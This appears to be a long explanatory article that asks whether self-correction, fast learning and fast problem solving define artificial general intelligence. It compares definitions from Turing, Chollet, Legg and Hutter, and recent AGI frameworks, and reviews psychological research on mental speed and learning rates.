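# Learning from mistakes and solving problems quickly as criteria for artificial general intelligence

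## What is being claimed, and what would make it true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability of a human being, but there is little agreement beyond that. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes AGI in its charter as autonomous systems better than people at most economically valuable work, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reported in 2024. *A Definition of AGI*, a paper by researchers from some thirty institutions, instead uses human cognition as the standard.

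Some researchers and forecasters hold that an AI system becomes generally intelligent when it can find and correct its own errors, learn new things fast and solve complex problems quickly. They focus less on which tasks a system can already do than on how it handles a task it cannot yet do. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models (models that work through a problem in written steps before they answer), gave a version of this view in a podcast in early 2026. He complained that models have no good way to revise what they know after a failure, and said he would not call any model AGI if it cannot work through difficulties and get unstuck, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*.

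Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar distinction at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. He told reporters that the model was "generally intelligent" but not AGI, Windows Central reported. One reason, according to Albergotti (2025) in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*, was that GPT-5 could not keep learning after release. By September 2026, OpenAI's president and the head of the chip maker Nvidia were both willing to say that AGI had arrived with a later model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

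### Three abilities

The phrase "learning from mistakes" covers two different abilities, and "solving problems quickly" adds a third. Self-correction is a system's ability to find and fix its own errors without being told the right answer. Learning speed is how little experience (examples, attempts or actions) a system needs to reach a given level of skill. Solving speed is how little time it needs to solve a problem, whether or not it learns anything.

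A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster than any person can, but it never learns. A student might need twenty minutes for the same multiplication, check the answer by division, find and fix a mistake in one of the carries, and never make that mistake again. The student does well on self-correction and learning speed but very badly on solving speed.

Self-correction and learning are also separate abilities. A typist who catches the same misspelling on every rereading but types it again the next morning is self-correcting without learning. A pupil may never notice her own errors but still learn quickly, needing a teacher to point out each one only once.

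The abilities may even conflict. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that young children's changeable minds make them fast, flexible learners but poor long-term planners. AI researchers also disagree about which ability matters. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) interviewed two people who worked on AGI long before the companies took up the term. Joscha Bach wants a system that has read far less than a person has and still learns better, which is a demand for learning speed. Ben Goertzel found that Astra did only what Goertzel could do alone, but faster. Goertzel welcomed the time saved but thought the model lacked a creative spark.

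### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Nearly all of the current argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as, at its core, this change in the weights.

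A model's weights stay fixed after release, even when a user praises or corrects an answer. The context varies. It consists of the text and other input the model can draw on while it works, including its own earlier notes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in a context of about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or some 25 novels. A chatbot may also store facts from past conversations in a separate database and look them up later. The publication *Transformer* compared this to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

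Companies freeze the weights partly because new training tends to overwrite what a network already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Malicious users could also easily corrupt a model that kept training on their messages. Continual learning means lasting improvement after release without the loss of earlier skills. In early 2026, Transformer described it as an unsolved problem.

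A language model can therefore learn from a mistake in a weak sense without learning from it in a strong sense. It may find an error, fix it and avoid it for the rest of a conversation, because the error and the fix both remain in the context. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so unless some note carries over, the same error is as likely as before. Whether such temporary improvement counts as "learning" is partly a matter of taste. Transformer used the word both ways, tying learning to the weights but also crediting GPT-3, a 2020 model, with learning from text in its context. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, took the stricter view that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence only during training.

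People usually use a model through a harness, the software that feeds the model input, carries out its actions and manages its memory and tools. The harness can change a test score a great deal, so the score measures the model and harness together. ARC Prize, an organisation that publishes tests of skill at unfamiliar tasks, ran Astra on its interactive test ARC-AGI-3 and recorded 62.7% with its standard harness. AGI Society reported a score of 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning state from one request to the next.

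ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Scoring is easiest when there is a verifier, which is anything that reliably checks an answer, such as a software test or a program that inspects every step of a mathematical proof. But verifiers make self-correction harder to judge, because a system that keeps submitting answers until the verifier accepts one has repaired its errors without finding them itself.

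### Four readings of the claim

The claim that AGI is the ability to correct one's own mistakes, learn quickly and solve problems quickly has at least four possible meanings. Evidence that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

Tworek and Altman both claim that a system without a particular ability is not AGI. Xu takes it as an axiom that anything that cannot learn is not intelligent, which excludes both calculators and programs that solve hard problems by trying every possibility. A counterexample would be a system with human breadth that lacks one of the abilities. Suppose a model with fixed weights did every kind of office and laboratory work for years as well as the people who do it now, but never got better at any of it. The model would be AGI by the standard in OpenAI's charter, making continual learning unnecessary, but Xu would not count it as AGI however good its work was.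 We can therefore test whether learning is necessary only if we first define AGI without mentioning learning.

A more practical version of the claim is that no system could in fact do such varied work for years without learning on the job. Experience can settle whether this is true. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body, lists whether AGI must learn as efficiently as humans among the points in active dispute. Leonard's case suggests some caution, since few viewers of *Memento* would deny that he has general intelligence. But he learned for decades before his injury, much as a language model learns before its release.

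If the abilities are sufficient for AGI, a single narrow system that has them is enough to refute the claim. A chess program that mastered a new opening within a handful of games, noticed its own blunders and moved instantly would have all three abilities, but it would not be general if it could do nothing except play chess. Musser uses the pocket calculator to make the broader point that how good a system is and how general it is are independent. A defender may answer that the system must have the abilities across everything that people can learn to do. This saves the claim by adding breadth to the premise, and the claim then depends mostly on breadth.

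Perhaps the abilities are merely useful evidence of AGI. How useful they are depends on the chance that an AGI would pass a given test, divided by the chance that a lesser system would pass it. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. Suppose an observer gives a system a 10% chance of being AGI, which is odds of 1 to 9, and every AGI would pass the test. If half of all lesser systems would also pass, the ratio is 2, so a pass raises the odds to 2 to 9 and the probability to only about 18%. If one in a hundred would pass, the ratio is 100 and the probability rises to about 92%.

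A finding that these abilities and breadth do not go together would count against the evidence reading. For instance, the fastest learners on a benchmark might do no better than slow ones on a wide range of unrelated work. AGI Society noted that ARC Prize itself warns against treating a full score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related point in Scientific American, that popular tests such as the bar exam cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. In terms of the ratio, this means that too many lesser systems pass such tests.

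On the strongest reading, the abilities mark a threshold: AGI begins when a system acquires them, and something important changes at that point. It would count against this reading if systems improved smoothly, if the abilities arrived years apart, or if the choice of harness determined whether a system qualified. Altman had given up looking for such a point by 2024, and said in an interview that AGI no longer seemed to be "a moment in time".

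### Where the idea comes from

In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an early electronic computer then in development, the British mathematician Alan Turing said, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience". He thought a program could do this by altering its own instructions. Over time the instructions might change beyond recognition but still produce the desired results, much more efficiently than before. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who has learnt much from a master and added much more, and he felt obliged to regard it as showing intelligence. He expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 human calculators but did not present this as a sign of intelligence, and he did not think a win at chess against an average player "very significant". In the terms used above, Turing treated a kind of learning as sufficient, but his claim was about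 intelligence rather than AGI.

Turing discussed errors in two places in the lecture. He first described how programs for the ACE would keep testing identities that should hold if all was well. If a check failed, the machine would stop and display which one. Such checks act as a verifier, which finds errors but doesn't repair them. Elsewhere, Turing took up an objection from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can separate all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would keep looking for new methods of proof. Turing replied that the machine could instead give occasional wrong answers, since mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques. In his words, "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." This argument allows the machine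 to make errors but does not yet require it to notice them.

In 1950 Turing proposed that programmers write a "child machine" and educate it, partly by reward and punishment, instead of trying to simulate an adult mind. He doubted that this required faster hardware, because the components of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He also expected a taught machine to be fallible, because it could never unlearn anything it had learnt with complete certainty.

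In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976), two American founders of AI research, proposed that a "physical symbol system", essentially a computer that stores and transforms structures of symbols, has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". They used the phrase for action of human scope, in which a system can behave in any real situation in a way that suits its own ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, "within some limits of speed and complexity". This definition requires a system to be fast enough but gives no credit for further speed. The same lecture also connects speed to intelligence. A system with limited resources generates possible solutions one after another until one passes the test that defines the problem, and for Newell and Simon its intelligence lies in "wise choices of what to do next". A good solver is quick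 because it tries few wrong candidates, but a crude one can be just as quick on better hardware, so solving time alone does not distinguish them.

Newell and Simon also used "sufficient" in a looser sense than the one above. They meant that any symbol system of adequate size could be organised further until it showed general intelligence, though many might never be organised that way. In a similarly loose form of the modern claim, a system that corrects itself and learns fast may fall short of AGI today but grow into it if left to learn, as Turing hoped the child machine would. A chess program would count against this claim only if it stayed narrow no matter how much else it had the chance to learn.

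The wording closest to the modern claim comes from psychology. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) defined intelligence as a very general mental capability, including reasoning, planning, solving problems and the ability to "learn quickly and learn from experience". The statement was first printed in the *Wall Street Journal* and reprinted with a history in 1997. Gottfredson wrote it during the public dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence, and much of the text concerns differences in IQ between racial groups. Of 131 experts invited to sign, 100 replied by the deadline and 52 signed. Seven of the 48 who declined thought that the statement did not represent the mainstream, and four disputed the concept of general intelligence.

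The definition sets no time limit on solving a problem and does not mention self-correction. It is also meant for comparing people, who all have a human range of abilities. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so learning one subject quickly is a fair sign that someone will learn others quickly. It is uncertain whether the same is true of machines.

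## How do definitions of intelligence treat learning, correction and time?

A definition of intelligence made for comparing people can ignore how they acquired their abilities, because people start with similar brains and live for a similar number of years. Machines vary far more: one program may reach a given level of skill after a few examples, while another may need more practice than a person could fit into a hundred lifetimes. A test of the finished skill would not distinguish them, so anyone defining intelligence for machines has to decide whether the amount of practice and the time taken should count.

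*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI partly by whether they describe a system that can learn to do tasks or one that can do them without further learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that the best-known recent proposals measure different quantities, so further evidence about AI systems will not by itself reconcile them.

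### Skill relative to what it cost

Chollet (2019), then a software engineer at Google, worked out the most detailed definition that makes learning central. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* equates intelligence with skill-acquisition efficiency, which is the skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. For one task and one course of training, the measure comes to:

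value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula adds this up over every course of training that would bring the system to the required skill, weighting each by its probability, and then averages over a chosen range of tasks. "Skill" is the target level of performance the tester sets, and "value" is a weight for how much the tester cares about the task.

Chollet measures the other three terms by the length of computer programs. For a game, the reference is the shortest program that plays it to the required standard. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system's starting state already supplies, from 0 for a blank slate to 1 for a system with the whole solution built in. Experience is the new and relevant information the system receives during training, added up step by step on the same scale. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the program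 that even a perfect solution to the training examples does not supply. It is 0 if the examples cover everything the system will meet, and close to 1 if the real games look nothing like them.

Chollet counts only new information as experience. He compares a fast and a slow learner that receive the same 100 steps of data. Once the fast learner has mastered the task, the remaining steps contain nothing new for it and add nothing to its experience. The slow learner still gets new information from those steps, so it accumulates more experience and scores lower. A system that starts out skilled also scores poorly, because its priors are high.

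Chollet's formula does not include time, and he mentions time efficiency only as an optional addition. The formula also has no separate term for self-correction, which raises a system's score only if it reduces the data the system needs.

In 1995, Pei Wang, a longtime AGI researcher, defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system never has enough facts or time to be sure of the best answer, so it must act on what it has and revise later. Xu weakens "insufficient" to "limited" so that ordinary machine learning still counts as intelligent, but keeps the point that a system with finite memory must eventually decide what to forget. Xu notes that Wang also requires an intelligent system to work in real time. The system must therefore adapt under time constraints, but the definition includes no scale that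 rates faster systems higher.

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, proposed replacing AGI as the field's goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it only by how fast it acquires new skills. Their main reason is that the number of possible skills is unlimited, so testing them one by one would never end, whereas speed of adaptation is a single quantity.

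Goldfeder and colleagues are less clear about what they mean by speed. In some passages they speak of adaptation time, in others of efficiency under realistic limits on resources. These can differ widely. A program that plays a million games against itself overnight adapts in little time but needs a very large number of games. Goldfeder and colleagues cite self-play with approval as a way to exceed human performance, which suggests that they would not count the million games against the program. Chollet's measure would count the games as experience. In the terms used earlier, Chollet measures learning speed, while Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence may combine learning speed with hardware speed.

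### Universal intelligence and the cost of computing

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, surveys earlier definitions and condenses them into one, that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

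The formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit one about one in a million.

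Breadth therefore matters a great deal. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue excelled in one complex environment but would fail in nearly all others, so its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

Learning speed also matters, because an agent can't go back and collect the reward it misses during a slow start. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at round 640 and leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on how much early reward is worth relative to later reward. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a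 weighting by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment's schedule of rewards determines how much reward an agent loses by starting slowly.

Legg and Hutter's definition does not penalize an agent for computing time. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits however long the agent needs to choose a move. Legg and Hutter accept the consequence that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would score as well as an ingenious program that behaved the same way. They considered definitions that mention limited resources, including Wang's, and called this addition "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real system has limited resources, a definition doesn't need to say so, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.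 They also argue that no one would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

The formula cannot be used directly as a test because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem, which no program can solve because it requires deciding for every program whether it will stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuited to evaluating real agents directly.

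Legg and Hutter themselves suggested one remedy that also makes time part of the measure. It uses Leonid Levin's version of complexity, known as Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. A very short program that runs for centuries then no longer counts as simple, and a computer can calculate the measure.

*Measuring Universal Intelligence* (José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, 2010) builds a test on this idea and also limits the agent's time. The agent has a fixed amount of physical time in each environment, and the examiner averages the rewards from its moves. Random play averages zero by design, so speed alone doesn't raise the expected score, but a faster agent has more moves from which to learn. Suppose two agents each need 50 moves to master an environment, and one moves every second while the other moves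 every ten seconds. In a 100-second session, the fast agent has 50 moves left to play at full skill, while the slow one makes only ten moves and is still learning when time runs out. The environments get harder after good results and easier after bad ones. The test is called an "anytime test" because the examiner can stop it at any point and get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

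### Definitions by what a system can do

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter mentions neither learning nor time. A system that does the work well enough counts as AGI under it, however the system acquired the ability. Time matters only indirectly, since few employers would pay for work that arrives too late.

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. The tasks a general system should be able to do include learning new skills. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of the time one level lower, at "Emerging AGI".

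*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, divides human cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. Two of them are "long-term memory storage", the ability to keep learning new information, and "speed", the ability to do simple mental tasks quickly. GPT-5 scored under 60% overall and 0% for memory storage. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system with no memory storage could still score 90% if it were perfect in everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the total score would largely hide this deficit, which they compare to amnesia.

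*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a more detailed framework from Google DeepMind. Legg co-wrote it nearly two decades after he and Hutter proposed scoring every possible agent with a single number. The new framework divides cognition into ten faculties instead of giving one overall score. For each faculty, testers would report where a system falls within a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

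Learning is one of the ten. It includes forming concepts and learning from reward and punishment, from watching others and from practice. Memory is separate, so failing to take in a new fact is a learning problem, while losing it later is a memory problem. Burnell and colleagues add that a robust system should keep learning and retain new skills over time.

Theirs is the only one of these definitions that lists error correction as a separate ability. It places error correction, along with error monitoring, under metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Error monitoring is noticing that one has made an error, and error correction is changing one's actions or strategy to fix it. Self-correction requires both. Turing's checks on the ACE detected errors but did not correct them.

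Processing speed is not among the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues still want testers to record it for every task, since a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They also reported large gaps in the available tests for learning and metacognition, so in early 2026 the framework could not yet produce a full profile of any system.

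### Two players compared

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the differences. System A scores 90 points at a game after a million practice games and never improves further, at this game or any other. System B scores 20 in its first game, reaches 90 after ten games, and learns other games just as fast.

| Definition | Which system comes first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A at first, then a tie | Only the work counts |
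| "Levels of AGI" | A at first on the game itself, then a tie; B on learning new skills | Learning is one task among many |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | B | If the game stands for one ability, A leads by 7 points there, but B can earn 10 for memory storage |
| Burnell and colleagues | Neither overall | A leads at first on problem solving, B on learning |
| Legg and Hutter | A on this game alone, B over many games | A's lead is small and B's is large |
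| Anytime test | B, unless it plays very slowly | Ten games must fit into the session |
| Chollet | B | A's skill was expensive |
| Wang | B | A no longer adapts |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | B | A's speed of adaptation is now zero |

The ranking under universal intelligence depends on how much weight the familiar game carries. Suppose that B improves by seven points a game. It collects 515 points in its first ten games, against 900 for A, and the two score equally from then on. Over 100 games A wins by 9,000 to 8,615. The formula does not count A's earlier practice against it, because it measures only performance from the start of the test. Suppose both systems also play an unfamiliar game, at which each starts with 20 points. A stays there and collects 2,000 points over 100 games, while B again collects 8,615. B comes first overall unless the familiar game carries more than 94.5% of the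 weight. Because the sum includes infinitely many environments, no game like chess comes near that share.

Chollet's measure favours B even on the familiar game. If the ten training games reveal 30% of what a 90-point player needs to know, the generalization difficulty is 0.7. A already has the entire solution, so its priors are 1, its experience is 0, and its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.7. B might start with a tenth of the solution and take in another 0.3 from the games, for a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75. On these made-up figures, B is two and a half times as intelligent as A. Starting the count before A's million practice games would not help A, because what it learned from them would move from priors to experience and the sum would stay the same.

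The definitions similarly lead to different conclusions about real systems. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under several families of definitions, the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on performance. Definitions based on skill acquisition or a profile of human abilities did not support it, and the economic definition was inconclusive without data on how far AI had replaced human labour. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so others might judge some of them differently.

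### Objections and replies

Critics of the performance definitions point out that someone other than the machine may have done the learning. Xu observes that when a machine follows a method its programmers supplied, the programmers solved the problem. On this view, A's 90 points reflect its training more than A itself. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a definition like OpenAI's is impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

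Neither point matters to someone who wants to predict a system's effect on the labour market, because A and a fully trained B are interchangeable for that purpose. A tester also doesn't need the complete list of tasks, just as an examiner doesn't need to ask every possible question. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes, not how, but they also call for private tasks that the system has never seen. Such tasks address much of Xu's complaint, since nobody can write down in advance the solution to a task they do not know. They also make a performance test more like a learning test.

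A separate dispute is whether humans are the right standard for generality. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of these resources and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement is largely about resources, because a learner who may be fully general given unlimited time is not fully general within a seventy-year life.

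One objection to universal intelligence is that nobody can calculate it. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although no one can check for every regularity, and in practice they run many partial tests. This is a fair defence of the definition, but the length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can alter which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents, but admit they know of no elegant solution.

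One complaint about the learning definitions is that they leave out too much of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An experienced surgeon who is now slow to pick up new techniques may still show great intelligence in the operating theatre. Chollet's answer is that such skill is a product of intelligence and should not be confused with the process that produced it.

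It is hard to say whether this is a discovery or a choice of words. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a precise replacement for a vague everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but never simply right or wrong. The replacement should stay close to ordinary use, be exact and simple, and help researchers find general laws. Chen compares six definitions, including learning efficiency, on these criteria and prefers one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions.

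The more serious objection to tests based on learning is that they measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Chollet published his definition together with ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. His formula averages over a broad range of tasks, but ARC samples a narrow one. Legg and Hutter had raised the same worry about giving IQ tests to machines. Examiners assume that a person who can complete number sequences has more general abilities too, but a computer program that completes them may be useless for anything else.

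Chollet conceded in 2019 that he had not established the validity of ARC. He could reply that this is a weakness of one test, not of his definition, and that a wider variety of unfamiliar tasks would reduce it. But variety alone cannot show that a test measures a general ability. That depends on whether machines that learn one task quickly also tend to learn unrelated tasks quickly, as is true of people.

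## Do fast learning and error correction mark general intelligence in people and animals?

According to *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*, psychologists cite correlations between people's scores on different mental tests as evidence for a general factor, g, a broad ability that contributes to very different tasks. The evidence that learning speed is general in the same way is much weaker.

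Researchers estimate g with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could produce the observed correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. In the simplest model, each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 would correlate at 0.48. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that g accounts for, which is 64% and 36% for these two tests. Because g summarises differences among people, nobody can calculate it from the scores of one person or one machine.

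### How much does mental speed matter?

The oldest explanation of g is that some people process information faster than others. *Binet's Error* traces the modern research to the 1970s, when psychologists began giving people tasks so easy that everyone could get them right and only their response times varied. They compared people to computers that run the same program on faster or slower processors. The main rival theory attributes g to cognitive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking. Schubert (2017) still considered speed a likely candidate for a single property that underlies many abilities.

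In a simple reaction-time task, a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears. In a four-choice task, the person presses whichever of four buttons matches the signal. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, gave both tasks to 2,196 Scottish people aged about 30, 50 and 69. They found that the strength of the relationship between intelligence and reaction time depended on the age group.

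*A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* combines 19 studies with 3,767 participants. The rule is that a person's slowest responses predict cognitive ability better than their fastest ones. Reaction time correlated with ability at −0.18 for fast responses, −0.28 for average ones and −0.33 for slow ones, meaning that people with higher ability tended to respond faster. The pattern may arise because slow responses reflect lapses of attention, which also matter in harder tests.

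These relationships are modest. A correlation of −0.28 accounts for about 8% of the differences in ability. If both measures follow a bell curve, the quicker of two randomly chosen people would have the higher ability score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even this may overstate the role of speed, because many ability tests have time limits. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* reports correlations of −0.17 to −0.36 between general processing speed and reasoning, with a warning that time limits on the reasoning tests could have inflated them.

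Speed is also hard to interpret without accuracy, because two equally able people can differ in speed if one is more cautious. Psychologists often model a quick decision as a gradual collection of evidence, in which a person samples one clue after another and answers once the clues for one option outnumber those for the other by some margin. If each clue points the right way 60% of the time, a person who answers at a margin of one needs a single clue and is right 60% of the time. A more cautious person with equally good clues, who waits for a margin of five, needs about 19 clues on average and is right 88% of the time.

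A more able person might get clues that are right 70% of the time. At a margin of three, this person needs about six clues and is right 93% of the time, making them slower than the hasty person but better than both of the others. Ranking people by speed alone would put the hasty person first, so a fair comparison has to hold accuracy constant or measure how accuracy changes with the time allowed.

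### Do fast learners learn everything fast?

Woodrow (1938), in *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice*, directly tested whether improvement is a general ability. Fifty-six people practised seven tasks for 39 days. They added long rows of numbers, solved anagrams, replaced letters with digits, crossed out vowels according to complicated rules, reproduced patterns of spots from memory, estimated lengths and drew tiny gates as fast as they could. They also took intelligence tests. With practice, the average score rose from 47 to 86 in adding and from 34 to 51 in anagrams.

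If learning speed were one general ability, people who gained most at adding would also have gained more at the other tasks. Woodrow found no factor common to all the gains, although some pairs of tasks shared one. The factor that most resembled g had loadings between −0.21 and 0.01 on the gains in six of the tasks. Only the gain in crossing out vowels had a noticeable loading, 0.35. Practice also did not make the tasks better measures of intelligence.

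A gain is the final score minus the initial score, which can be a misleading measure of learning. Going from 90 correct answers to 95 may take more improvement than going from 40 to 45, so a person who starts high can look like a slow learner. Woodrow expected that a different scale would considerably change the conclusions about gains. Fifty-six people are also very few for an analysis of 33 variables.

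Later studies found that some kinds of learning do correlate with intelligence. In *Learning of three-term contingencies correlates with Raven scores*, people had to learn which action leads to which outcome in which situation. Their learning rate correlated at about 0.5 with scores on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. At that strength, the faster of two learners would be the better reasoner two times out of three. Learning simple word pairs or lists did not correlate significantly with Raven scores. Performance on several processing tasks correlated with Raven scores, but not significantly with the rate of learning contingencies. Learning speed and mental speed thus seem to be partly separate in people, and each has its own connection to reasoning.

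The result for simple associations may depend on the test. In *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed*, Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009) found a link between associative learning and intelligence that remained after they allowed for processing speed and working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. In a three-year study of children, described in PsyPost's *Reasoning and memory skills build on each other in growing children*, a spurt in reasoning was followed a year later by better-than-expected associative memory, and vice versa. Fast learning may therefore be partly a result of good reasoning as well as a cause of it.

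Dynamic testing tries to measure learning ability more directly. The examiner gives a test, teaches the person how to solve such problems, and then tests again or counts how many hints the person needed. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the example of two children who would score the same on an ordinary test because both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old on their own. With some help, one solves problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. The method is most appealing where children have had unequal schooling, since a low first score may reflect missed teaching. But a score based on improvement has the same weaknesses as Woodrow's gains, and it also depends on how well the teaching suits the child.

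### Do students learn at nearly the same rate?

In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that students differ greatly in what they know at the start but very little in how fast they learn. They used 27 datasets from educational software, covering nearly 7,000 learners and 1.3 million practice attempts in mathematics, science, language and computer science. Their statistical model fits a straight line for each student, with the starting point representing initial knowledge and the slope representing the gain per attempt.

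According to the summary in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026), a typical student got about 65% of first attempts at a skill right, and each further attempt raised the odds of a correct answer by about 9%. To reach 80% accuracy, a student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th percentile needed about four. Students differed less in learning rate: one at the 25th percentile needed about eight attempts, and one at the 75th needed about seven. Learning rates varied far more between skills than between students.

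In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger concluded that a student with fewer past opportunities may find a subject harder at first but, with persistence, "will make just as much progress as anyone else". Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found similarly small differences in learning rate among more than 15,000 students using a mathematics tutoring program, although they had doubts about how well the model fitted their data. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* describes nearly parallel learning curves in a general chemistry course, where the middle half of students started with between 54% and 69% correct.

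Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the model starts measuring learning only after the initial lesson. If one student understands most of the lesson and another understands little, the model treats the difference as initial knowledge, even if neither knew anything before the lesson. Skycak also thinks learning rates differ more than Koedinger's wording suggests. The median figures imply that a student at the 75th percentile gains roughly 22% more per attempt than one at the 25th.

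Lee and colleagues found a further problem when they fitted the same model to 26 of the original data sets. Some students had practised a skill only a few times and others hundreds of times. Learning usually slows with practice, so a line through someone's first ten attempts is steeper than a line through their first three hundred. Tutoring programs often make the problem worse by moving fast learners on early. When Lee and colleagues used only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% across the 20 data sets they could test this way. The spread in initial knowledge hardly changed.

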